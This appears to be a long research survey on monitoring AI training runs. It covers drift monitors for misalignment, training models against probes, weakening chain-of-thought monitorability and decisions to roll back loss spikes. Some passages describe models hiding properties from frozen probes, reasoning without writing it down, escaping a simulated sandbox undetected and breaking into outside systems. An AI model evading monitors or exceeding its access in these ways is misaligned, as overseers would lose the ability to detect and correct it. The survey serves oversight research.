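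If the average along the harmlessness direction was 4.0 at the start and is 3.1 now, the drift is −0.9. Seven such numbers describe each checkpoint. The prompts cover everyday subjects such as music and loneliness, and the model does not have to write an answer. Both make it less likely that a model behaving well only because it is being tested would distort the result.

Because the directions stay fixed, drift along them may mean only that the representation has rotated, as with a frozen probe. Nghiem and colleagues therefore trained another model to predict misbehaviour from the seven numbers instead of interpreting them directly.

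To get examples for this, the researchers fine-tuned four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets, using LoRA instead of updating all the weights. Three datasets contained harmful material, namely insecure code, bad medical advice and a mixture in which a few answers comply with harmful requests. The fourth was ordinary school mathematics. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded the model's answers to unrelated questions. The misalignment rate was the share of usable answers that scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment, and a checkpoint counted as dangerous if this rate was above 6 percent. For each language model, the researchers trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the misalignment rate from the seven drifts.

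### Results on new datasets

The researchers tested the monitor on three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations. The 36 runs on these datasets produced 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous. The table compares the seven drifts with simpler signals.

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
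| Drift along seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Drift along one combined axis | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Overall size of the drift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of traits mattered. Monitoring seven unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9 percent of dangerous checkpoints, and monitoring random directions missed 43.9 percent.

The combined axis accounts for 78.6 percent of the variation among the calibration runs. Movement along it means less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. Plotting only this axis can hide large differences in misalignment, since two Llama runs reached almost the same point on it with misalignment rates of 4.0 and 29.2 percent. The full set of seven drifts differed between those runs. On the test data, honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility alone gave the same alarms as all seven.

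The monitor gave very little notice. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised an alarm before the first dangerous checkpoint in four, at that checkpoint in 16, and after it in four. The average notice was 0.4 steps. The monitor is therefore a low-compute way to choose which checkpoints to test, rather than a way to predict danger.

### Drift during harmless fine-tuning

Any fine-tuning changes a model's representations, so a monitor has to distinguish harmful change from ordinary change. To test this, Nghiem and colleagues took a dataset of dangerous advice about extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a harmless answer to each question. They trained each model separately on the dangerous answers and on the harmless ones.

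The harmless runs also drifted along the combined axis, 72 percent as far as the dangerous runs in Llama and 65 percent as far in Qwen. Yet their measured misalignment rates were at most 0.46 percent, compared with 7.4 to 26.4 percent in the dangerous runs. The monitor missed 6.2 percent of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9 percent of safe ones. All six checkpoints it missed were close to the threshold, with misalignment rates between 6 and 8.4 percent.

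"Harmless" here means only that the model did not become broadly misaligned. The ordinary instructions that made Guan and colleagues' models easier to jailbreak might also have counted as harmless, because this test uses ordinary questions instead of attacks.

The size of the drift was much less informative under full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights, than under LoRA. Drift built up over about 60 steps with LoRA but reached its full size by step 10 with full fine-tuning, so it could not indicate how far misalignment had progressed. When applied to full fine-tuning, monitors calibrated on LoRA runs missed about 22 percent of dangerous checkpoints, although they flagged at most 2.6 percent of safe ones. They still ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones more than 90 percent of the time, which suggests that much of the problem was the threshold for flagging a checkpoint.

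Other changes also required recalibration. Without it, the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. After calibration on that model's own runs, it missed 16.4 percent. Even rewording the instructions that define the traits raised the miss rate from 1.8 to 8.8 percent at the same threshold. Recalibration did not restore reliable detection for models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began.

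Calibration also requires dangerous examples. When the researchers removed all the harmful-advice datasets from an enlarged calibration set, the monitor still missed only 7.6 percent of dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed the extreme-sports data, it missed 68 percent. A developer would therefore have to misalign copies of a model deliberately to learn what its misalignment looks like. This is practical for short fine-tuning runs but much less so for a long reinforcement learning run, and nobody knows whether misalignment from reinforcement learning would produce the same drift. The monitor has also not been tested on hidden backdoors or on models that recognise when someone is testing them.

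### How many alarms would be true

In the test, 46 percent of checkpoints were dangerous, because the researchers chose datasets meant to cause misalignment. In ordinary training the share should be far lower. If a fraction $\pi$ of checkpoints is dangerous, and the monitor misses a fraction $m$ of those and flags a fraction $f$ of the safe ones, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are true} = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}.$$

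If 100 of 10,000 checkpoints were dangerous, the monitor would flag about 98 of them and 198 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only about a third of those 296 alarms would be correct.

The next table includes persona vectors for comparison. Researchers introduced these directions for character traits in 2025 to monitor, predict and reduce personality changes during fine-tuning. Nghiem and colleagues derived a vector for "evil" from the activations behind a model's written responses, then used drift along it to predict misalignment. This method missed 3.7 percent of dangerous checkpoints but flagged 25.5 percent of safe ones.

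| Checkpoints that are dangerous | True alarms, seven trait drifts | True alarms, persona vector |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 98% | 77% |
| 10% | 85% | 30% |
| 1% | 33% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.4% |

The two methods look fairly similar in the first row and very different in the third, because false alarms matter more when danger is rare. The comparison is somewhat unfair to persona vectors, since it uses one trait against seven. The result also depends on how the researchers converted drift into a prediction. With a random forest, the persona vector flagged only 8.4 percent of safe checkpoints but missed 14.7 percent of dangerous ones. If 1 percent of checkpoints were dangerous, about 9 percent of its alarms would be correct.

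A monitor can be useful even when two-thirds of its alarms are false. In the example, a developer would run the full behavioural test on about 300 checkpoints instead of 10,000 and miss about two dangerous ones. The developer would decide separately what to do when that test confirms an alarm.

The figure of a third is also uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the monitor's false-alarm rate runs from 0.4 to 4.4 percent, so if 1 percent of checkpoints were dangerous, between 18 and 71 percent of alarms would be true. All five false alarms in the main test came from runs that later became dangerous, so they could equally count as early warnings. The 12 runs that stayed safe produced none. If false alarms are rarer in safe runs, the calculation is too pessimistic, but 12 runs are too few to show that they are. Even if a fifth of safe runs produced a false alarm, there would be about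 a 7 percent chance of seeing none in 12.

Reading activations is not always the most accurate option either. Guan and colleagues compared probes, which read activations, with monitors that read only text at recognising harmful responses from a 32-billion-parameter model. One probe and one text monitor each caught 92.8 percent of the harmful responses, but the probe also flagged 6.8 percent of safe responses, compared with 0.2 percent for the text monitor. If 1 percent of responses were harmful, 12 percent of the probe's alarms would be correct, compared with 82 percent of the text monitor's. The probe needs much less compute because it reuses activations the model has already computed. These results concern single responses, so they do not show that text monitors would be better at detecting gradual drift.

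### Training a model against its monitor

A developer who has a detector for an unwanted property can train the model until the detector no longer finds it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) examines whether this removes the property or only hides it.

The researchers fitted probes to distinguish harmful from harmless text, or dishonest from honest text. At each training step, the model wrote answers, the probes scored the activations that produced them, and a LoRA update moved those activations towards the desired side. A second term in the loss kept the model's behaviour on ordinary instructions close to the original. The researchers kept some probes frozen and refitted others after every update, using the same labelled texts but the model's current activations.

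In a simplified example, suppose two activations are both +2 for harmful text and both −2 for harmless text, and the probe uses only the first. Training can push the first activation to −2 whatever the model writes. The probe then detects nothing, although the second activation still distinguishes harmful text from harmless text. A refitted probe would start to use the second activation, so changing only the first would no longer hide harmful text.

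The experiments followed this pattern. With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero while the models' harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. With refitted probes, harmfulness fell substantially, and scores on tests of general ability stayed close to the original. In the honesty experiment, the model's score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with several.

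Training against harmfulness probes made the models' answers less harmful, but not always better. The models explicitly refused at most 1 percent of harmful requests. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers were garbled, especially those from the Mistral model. The probe defined what the model should avoid but not what a good answer would be. The model trained for honesty, by contrast, gave coherent answers and challenged false claims.

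The unwanted properties also remained readable. New probes fitted after training ranked harmful text above harmless text 85 to 90 percent of the time, compared with 88 to 89 percent before. For dishonesty, the figures were 98 to 99 percent afterwards and 99 percent before. This is evidence against the view that using interpretability tools in training ruins them and that developers should therefore never do it. But the researchers measured readability on labelled texts like those used to fit the probes. This test would miss a model that still recognised dishonesty in such texts but represented its own dishonesty in a new way. The researchers also did not try attacks designed to fool the probes, though earlier research found that such attacks can work.

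Nghiem and colleagues deliberately freeze their seven directions, so penalizing drift along them could likewise stop the alarms without stopping the misbehaviour. This problem could arise even if a developer never adds the monitor to the loss. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that developers who use a monitor to find and fix flaws in their training environments over many runs may gradually select for models whose misbehaviour the monitor does not detect.

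### Written reasoning that becomes less informative

That warning concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Developers use it to look for harmful plans, so a decline in how much it reveals is itself an unwanted change.

Training can cause such a decline in several ways. As reinforcement learning continues, the text may drift away from the human writing the model first learned from. Rewards for attractive final answers can also affect the reasoning, because mostly the same weights produce both. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two scores as early warnings. Legibility measures whether a person can follow the text, and coverage measures whether the text contains all the reasoning needed for the answer. Neither score shows whether the model reached its answer the way the text describes.

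In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that the leading models had little ability to control what they wrote in their reasoning, and presented this as reassuring. By November, OpenAI's researchers were less optimistic. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied this control and the ability to solve problems without written reasoning, both of which make a model harder to monitor. Lower perplexity in pretraining and some architectural changes made models better at reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies, but conclude that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

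draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence that models with lower perplexity after pretraining can do more without writing their reasoning down. Perplexity falls whenever the loss does, so monitoring may get worse precisely because pretraining is going well. Unlike with Pythia's dip on the name task, there is no reason to expect further training to bring a recovery.

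The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found the same trend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. The Chinese news site Ifeng gave some of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

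Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although this was still hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested whether models could do this only when instructed to, so the result does not show how often they do it unprompted.

In another test, the institute told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of episodes, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all episodes. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

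### Whether these changes are temporary

None of these results establishes a temporary reversal, and most of the studies were not designed to find one. AISI compared different models, so its figures cannot show a dip and recovery within one training run. Ifeng reports that the institute saw no sign that the trend across models would reverse by itself. Wang, Low and colleagues related monitorability to pretraining and later training in general terms, but did not identify a temporary dip.

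The trait-space study came closer, because it followed individual runs. But its timing analysis is based on when a run first became dangerous, so it does not show whether any run later became safe again. Each run had only 13 checkpoints, and under full fine-tuning most of the drift happened before the first measurement. In the probe experiments, harmfulness either fell or levelled off at a high value.

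A loss of monitorability can be reversed with further training, at least in small experiments. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor for different reasons: pressure to shorten it, training against a monitor, and fine-tuning on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three. The reward doesn't use a monitor, which avoids training the model to evade one. Because the recovery came from deliberate retraining, it is not an example of a regression that passed by itself.

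To find out whether monitorability ever dips and recovers, a developer could save checkpoints throughout reinforcement learning and use the same tests on each to measure legibility, coverage, and how well the model solves problems without writing out its reasoning. A recovery in these scores would be good news. But if signs of misbehaviour appeared in the reasoning and then faded, the model might have stopped misbehaving or only stopped writing about it. Low coverage at the later checkpoints would make the second explanation more plausible.

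## Deciding whether to continue, investigate or roll back

When a measure gets worse, an overseer can let training continue, investigate, or roll back to an earlier checkpoint. Developers have the most practice making this choice with loss spikes, because a spike shows up in the training loss within a few steps.

### How developers handle loss spikes

In 2022, engineers dealt with spikes largely by hand. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model had about 20. According to *COPUS*, PaLM's developers restarted about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch that had triggered it. When the loss of Meta's 175-billion-parameter model diverged, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (*OPT*, 2022) lowered the learning rate and went back to an earlier checkpoint. They chose checkpoints after which the activations in the last layer would shrink instead of growing without limit, so they were already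 using an internal measure to decide how far to go back.

By 2025, developers were treating short and long spikes differently. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a 300-billion-parameter model, states that narrow spikes last a few steps and do little harm, while wide ones can push benchmark scores close to random guessing. The model's developers skipped the affected update, put its data back into later batches and lowered the learning rate if the spike persisted. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a system that automatically rolled back training only for wide spikes, to avoid wasting computation on spikes that would pass.

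Its successor, *K2-Horizon*, gives exact thresholds. Every 30 minutes, a program checked the recent losses and restarted the run if the loss was above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and above 1.2 in at least one of them. During the pretraining of the largest model, the developers also rolled back past the latest checkpoint 40 times. The longest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, just under 1 percent of pretraining. Of the 376 spikes in that model's records, 222 were on branches the developers abandoned.

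A short rollback did not always work. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run restarted from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked at nearly the same place. Rolling back to step 196,000 got the run past this point, but new spikes appeared later. The run then restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 worked. The program does not limit such repeats, because the developers want repeated failures to alert an engineer.

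Bad data alone cannot explain spikes like these. The 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon models were trained on the same batches at every step, but the smaller model had 509 spikes and the larger had 105.

Changing something after a rollback can help prevent another spike. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) found that rollbacks alone did not stop spikes from recurring. The model sends each token through a few of many "expert" subnetworks, and the paper traced the spikes to extreme values in those layers. When a spike occurred, the training software went back a short way and temporarily chose the experts using slightly older weights. This kept training stable, although the reason is not fully understood.

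Many spikes need no response. *BioMatrix* (2026), a report on a model for biology, compares checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike and finds no meaningful change in the loss on unseen data. But a run that has recovered from many spikes may still fail to recover from the next one. In 2025, Marin, an open project to train language models, let a 32-billion-parameter run continue through many spikes because the loss always recovered quickly. After a later, small spike, the loss settled at a higher level. Skipping the problematic step did not help. The developers then added a component that limits attention scores and continued from the existing weights, and the model caught up within about 6.5 billion tokens.

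### What safety documents cover

A loss monitor cannot detect dishonesty or a dangerous ability. Developers address these in safety policies and in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy to pause both development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A company can keep such a promise only if it tests models before training ends.

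Anthropic substantially revised the policy in February 2026. The version that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), centres on risk reports and includes outside review. It has no section heading about checkpoints during training, although the section on the scope and timing of risk reports could cover them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 says that the company takes snapshots throughout training but reports results from the final ones unless otherwise noted. One exception is grader awareness, the model's awareness that its work will be graded. It rose during training, which the final snapshot alone would not have shown.

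K2-Horizon's developers tested each model after every stage of mid-training, which comes between pretraining and post-training. They also released 380 checkpoints, so outside researchers can look for regressions in the finished runs.

### Checks to make before deciding

An overseer can start with the checks that need the least computation. If one of them explains the regression, the rest may be unnecessary.

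**Repeating the measurement** helps rule out chance and faulty tests. If accuracy is near 50 percent and the overseer tests two checkpoints on separate sets of 400 prompts, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a five-point fall could easily be chance. The software may also be at fault. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), one part of the loss shifted when the developers moved training to a different cluster, only because of how the software calculated it. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had found errors in its monitoring and evaluation processes while developing Claude Mythos Preview.

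If the measure comes from a probe, the overseer should also refit the probe. Goodfire, an interpretability company, warns in its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that tools for reading a model can become outdated as training changes what the model's components represent. If the regression persists after refitting, a rotation of the representation alone does not explain it.

The overseer can **recompute the loss of a saved checkpoint in higher precision**. If it looks normal in float32 or float64, rounding distorted the original measurement. To find out whether rounding also affected the training itself, the overseer has to rerun the steps before the regression in higher precision, as in the float64 test for slingshots. Computing the logits in both bfloat16 and float32 from the same final-layer activations takes less compute and can give an early warning. When Chen and colleagues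 trained models at low precision, the difference between the two sets of logits grew by orders of magnitude before each lasting rise in the loss.

K2-Horizon's largest model had an average loss of 0.88 at the end of its first phase of pretraining. In the second phase, the average was 1.10 at the start and 0.98 at the end. The model had not necessarily got worse, because the two phases used different text. The overseer should therefore compare checkpoints on the same held-out text rather than wait for the loss to return to 0.88. Automatic thresholds also need adjusting, since losses in the second phase were often above 0.97 without any spike.

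A jump in the loss just after a planned change may be a normal effect of the change. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports a large spike at the start of fine-tuning, after which the loss fell below its starting level. Higher learning rates made the spike larger but the final loss lower. If no setting has changed and the average of recent checkpoints is no worse, noise is the more likely explanation.

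**Comparing the run with other seeds or smaller runs** shows whether the recipe usually produces the regression. Its absence at other model sizes is weaker evidence. Marin's trials with 22 billion and 70 billion parameters were smooth, but its 32-billion-parameter run later began to spike. In *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), models with fewer than ten layers had no spikes, while deeper ones had spikes from which the loss did not recover by itself.

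**Testing which components are responsible.** The overseer can copy suspect components from a checkpoint before the decline into the current model. If this restores the score, and copying randomly chosen components does not, the suspect components contribute to the problem. This test guards against blaming a signal that only accompanies the regression, like the misleading direction that Dahiya and Blondin found for repeated names. Dahiya and Blondin could also copy a head from the finished model, which an overseer can't do during a run. The test locates the problem but does not show whether it is temporary.

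A developer can branch the run and wait. The developer first decides what will count as recovery, then saves the weights and optimizer state and lets a copy continue for a fixed period. A second copy can run with a changed setting to test a possible remedy. A branch can end before a lasting problem appears. Chen and colleagues trained two 404-million-parameter models whose losses were nearly identical for most of training, until the one with the higher learning rate began to deteriorate permanently.

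### When waiting pays

Suppose that rolling back costs $R$ and removes the fault, and that waiting costs nothing if the model recovers and $F$ if it does not. If the chance of recovery is $p$, waiting costs $F(1-p)$ on average, so it is the cheaper choice when

$$p > 1 - \frac{R}{F}.$$

If an unrecovered fault is ten times as bad as rolling back, waiting is better only when recovery is more than 90 percent likely. If the overseer also thinks only a third of such alarms are true, the required chance of recovery falls to 70 percent.

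The choice between waiting and rolling back can depend on which earlier runs count as similar. The name-choice dip appeared in all ten runs of Pythia 160M. Suppose an overseer knows of ten similar runs that all recovered. A standard cautious estimate adds one imagined recovery and one imagined failure, so the estimated chance of recovery is 11 out of 12, or 92 percent. Waiting then has an expected penalty of 0.83, slightly less than the penalty for rolling back. With eight recoveries, the estimate would be exactly 90 percent and the two penalties would be equal. If the overseer also counts the two small web-text models that did not learn to prefer the correct name strongly, the estimate falls to 11 out of 14, or 79 percent, and the expected penalty for waiting rises to 2.1.

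Rolling back would probably not remove this dip, since it seems to be a normal stage in training these models. Suppose the run ends well with probability $p$ if the developer waits and $s$ if they roll back and replay. If rolling back loses $R$ and a bad ending loses $F$, the expected loss is $F(1-p)$ from waiting and $R + F(1-s)$ from rolling back, so waiting is better when $p > s - R/F$. This always holds when the developer replays the same recipe from before the dip, because then $s = p$. Rolling back makes sense only if the developer changes something or if the fault depended on chance.

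Low rank seems to favor rolling back over waiting, but only if there is a healthy checkpoint to return to. Only 8 percent of Gowda and Mittal's low-rank runs recovered, which gives waiting an expected cost of 9.2. Including runs that succeeded despite low rank, about 25 percent reached the loss target, which lowers the expected cost to 7.5, still far more than 1. In their repeat of the experiment, however, every network that ended up stuck was already stuck after one training step, so there was no healthy checkpoint. The alternative to waiting was to restart with better settings, which loses very little training at that stage. The 8 percent figure also doesn't apply to the early fall in rank in Pythia and OLMo-2, which reversed during normal training.

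An overseer can also run a short trial before deciding. The table assumes that a trial carries a penalty of 0.2 and always reveals whether the model will recover, and that the developer rolls back if the model won't recover.

| Chance of recovery | Wait | Roll back now | Short trial first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 9.2 | 1 | 1.12 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 92% | 0.8 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.21 |

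The trial uses the fewest resources on average when the chance of recovery is between 20 and about 98 percent. Real trials are less reliable, which narrows this range.

The 10 to 1 ratio is only an example. If a fault would have ruined the whole pretraining run of K2-Horizon's largest model, even the run's deepest rollback would have wasted less than a hundredth as much training, so waiting would have required more than 99 percent confidence in recovery. A fault that the developer notices soon wastes far less training, because the developer can still roll back. Keeping old checkpoints therefore makes waiting safer.

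Repeated rollbacks are riskier when the alarm concerns misbehaviour. Suppose that 90 percent of replays contain the fault and that the monitor misses the fault in a tenth of those. If the developer keeps replaying until the monitor finds nothing, 9 percent of replays pass with the fault and 10 percent pass without it, so the accepted model has a 47 percent chance of being faulty. The developer needs to remove the cause of the fault and test the resulting model in a different way.

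### Three simple rules

Stopping training whenever a measure falls would have interrupted Pythia during the name-choice dip and every Pythia and OLMo-2 run during the early collapse in rank. The training histories that led to K2-Horizon's six models contain 977 spikes, so the developers would have had to roll back hundreds of times for spikes they could leave alone. This rule also fails if the overseer watches the wrong measure. When Llama 2 trained only on Basque, its loss on Basque improved while its in-context learning collapsed.

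A fixed waiting time avoids many unnecessary stops, but regressions vary widely in length. In the first phase of pretraining K2-Horizon's largest model, half of the spikes that remained in the final training history lasted four steps or fewer. Pythia 160M's recall of capitals got worse for about 2,500 steps, and in Power and colleagues' grokking experiment, the loss on unseen examples rose for about 100,000 steps. A wait of 5,000 steps would be far too long for a severe spike and would end the grokking run long before the model generalized. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, in-context learning disappeared permanently, so waiting would only have increased the amount of training the developer had to discard.

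Comparing a run with reference runs handles these differences better, because it shows the overseer how deep and long a normal dip is. This comparison would have let runs continue through all but the most extreme name-choice dips. But it can make a lasting loss look normal if every reference run has the same loss, as could happen with in-context learning. It also gives no warning while a run that will later fail still resembles a healthy one, as in Chen and colleagues' pair.

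Of the three, comparison with reference runs works best on these cases, if the overseer also knows whether the reference runs ended with the ability intact. The overseer can then use those runs to decide how long to wait. Without suitable reference runs, a short branch is safer than a fixed rule.

### Faults in an unreleased model

One could argue that a temporary fault does not matter if the model is not acting in the world. During ordinary pretraining, a model only predicts text, and nobody relies on the faulty checkpoint. The public will use the finished model, so developers could reasonably focus their tests on that model.

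The argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, in which models take actions. K2-Horizon's largest model practised in sandboxes, with a search engine and with simulated users. A mistake in setting up such an environment can affect systems outside it. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems because a misconfiguration had given them internet access. These happened during cybersecurity tests, but a training environment could have the same flaw.

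A temporary fault can also affect later training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, so if a model briefly finds a way to cheat that scores well, training will encourage it. Averaging checkpoints can also preserve a fault. The largest K2-Horizon model began mid-training from the average of four checkpoints, so a single faulty checkpoint would have contributed a quarter of that average.

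Recording temporary faults also helps developers test the finished model. Anthropic acknowledges that finding a model's most concerning behaviours before release remains difficult, and bad behaviour in an earlier checkpoint shows developers what to look for, even when the usual tests no longer detect it. A fault in pretraining may therefore justify only a note and a later test, but misbehaviour by a model with access to tools is good reason to pause at once.

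### Recoveries in older models

Past recoveries are most informative when researchers know the mechanism and can check that the new model shares it. The early collapse in rank followed the same pattern in Pythia and OLMo-2 across a wide range of sizes. Four K2-Horizon models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens also had nearly identical loss curves after rescaling, even though one was sparse, meaning it used only some of its weights for each token. An overseer could use the smaller models' curves to judge whether a larger one was training as expected.

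For loss spikes, the case for extrapolating is weaker. Farid lists the cause of spikes in large pretraining runs as an open problem, so an overseer cannot check whether spikes in a new model have the same cause. Even a modest change to the training recipe can affect when spikes occur. In K2-V2, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40 percent of training, compared with 52 percent in the K2-Horizon model most like it. The developers suspect the difference arose because they kept the learning rate high for longer. DeepSeek-V4's spikes involved expert layers, which dense models do not have.

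The cost calculation can include this doubt. Suppose ten older models all recovered, which gives the estimate of 92 percent, and the overseer is 80 percent sure that a new model will behave like them. If it does not, its chance of recovery is unknown, so assume 50 percent. The overall chance of recovery is then 83 percent, and waiting has an expected cost of 1.67, compared with 1 for rolling back and 0.37 for a short trial. Waiting has a lower expected cost than rolling back only if the overseer is more than 96 percent sure that the new model will behave like the old ones.
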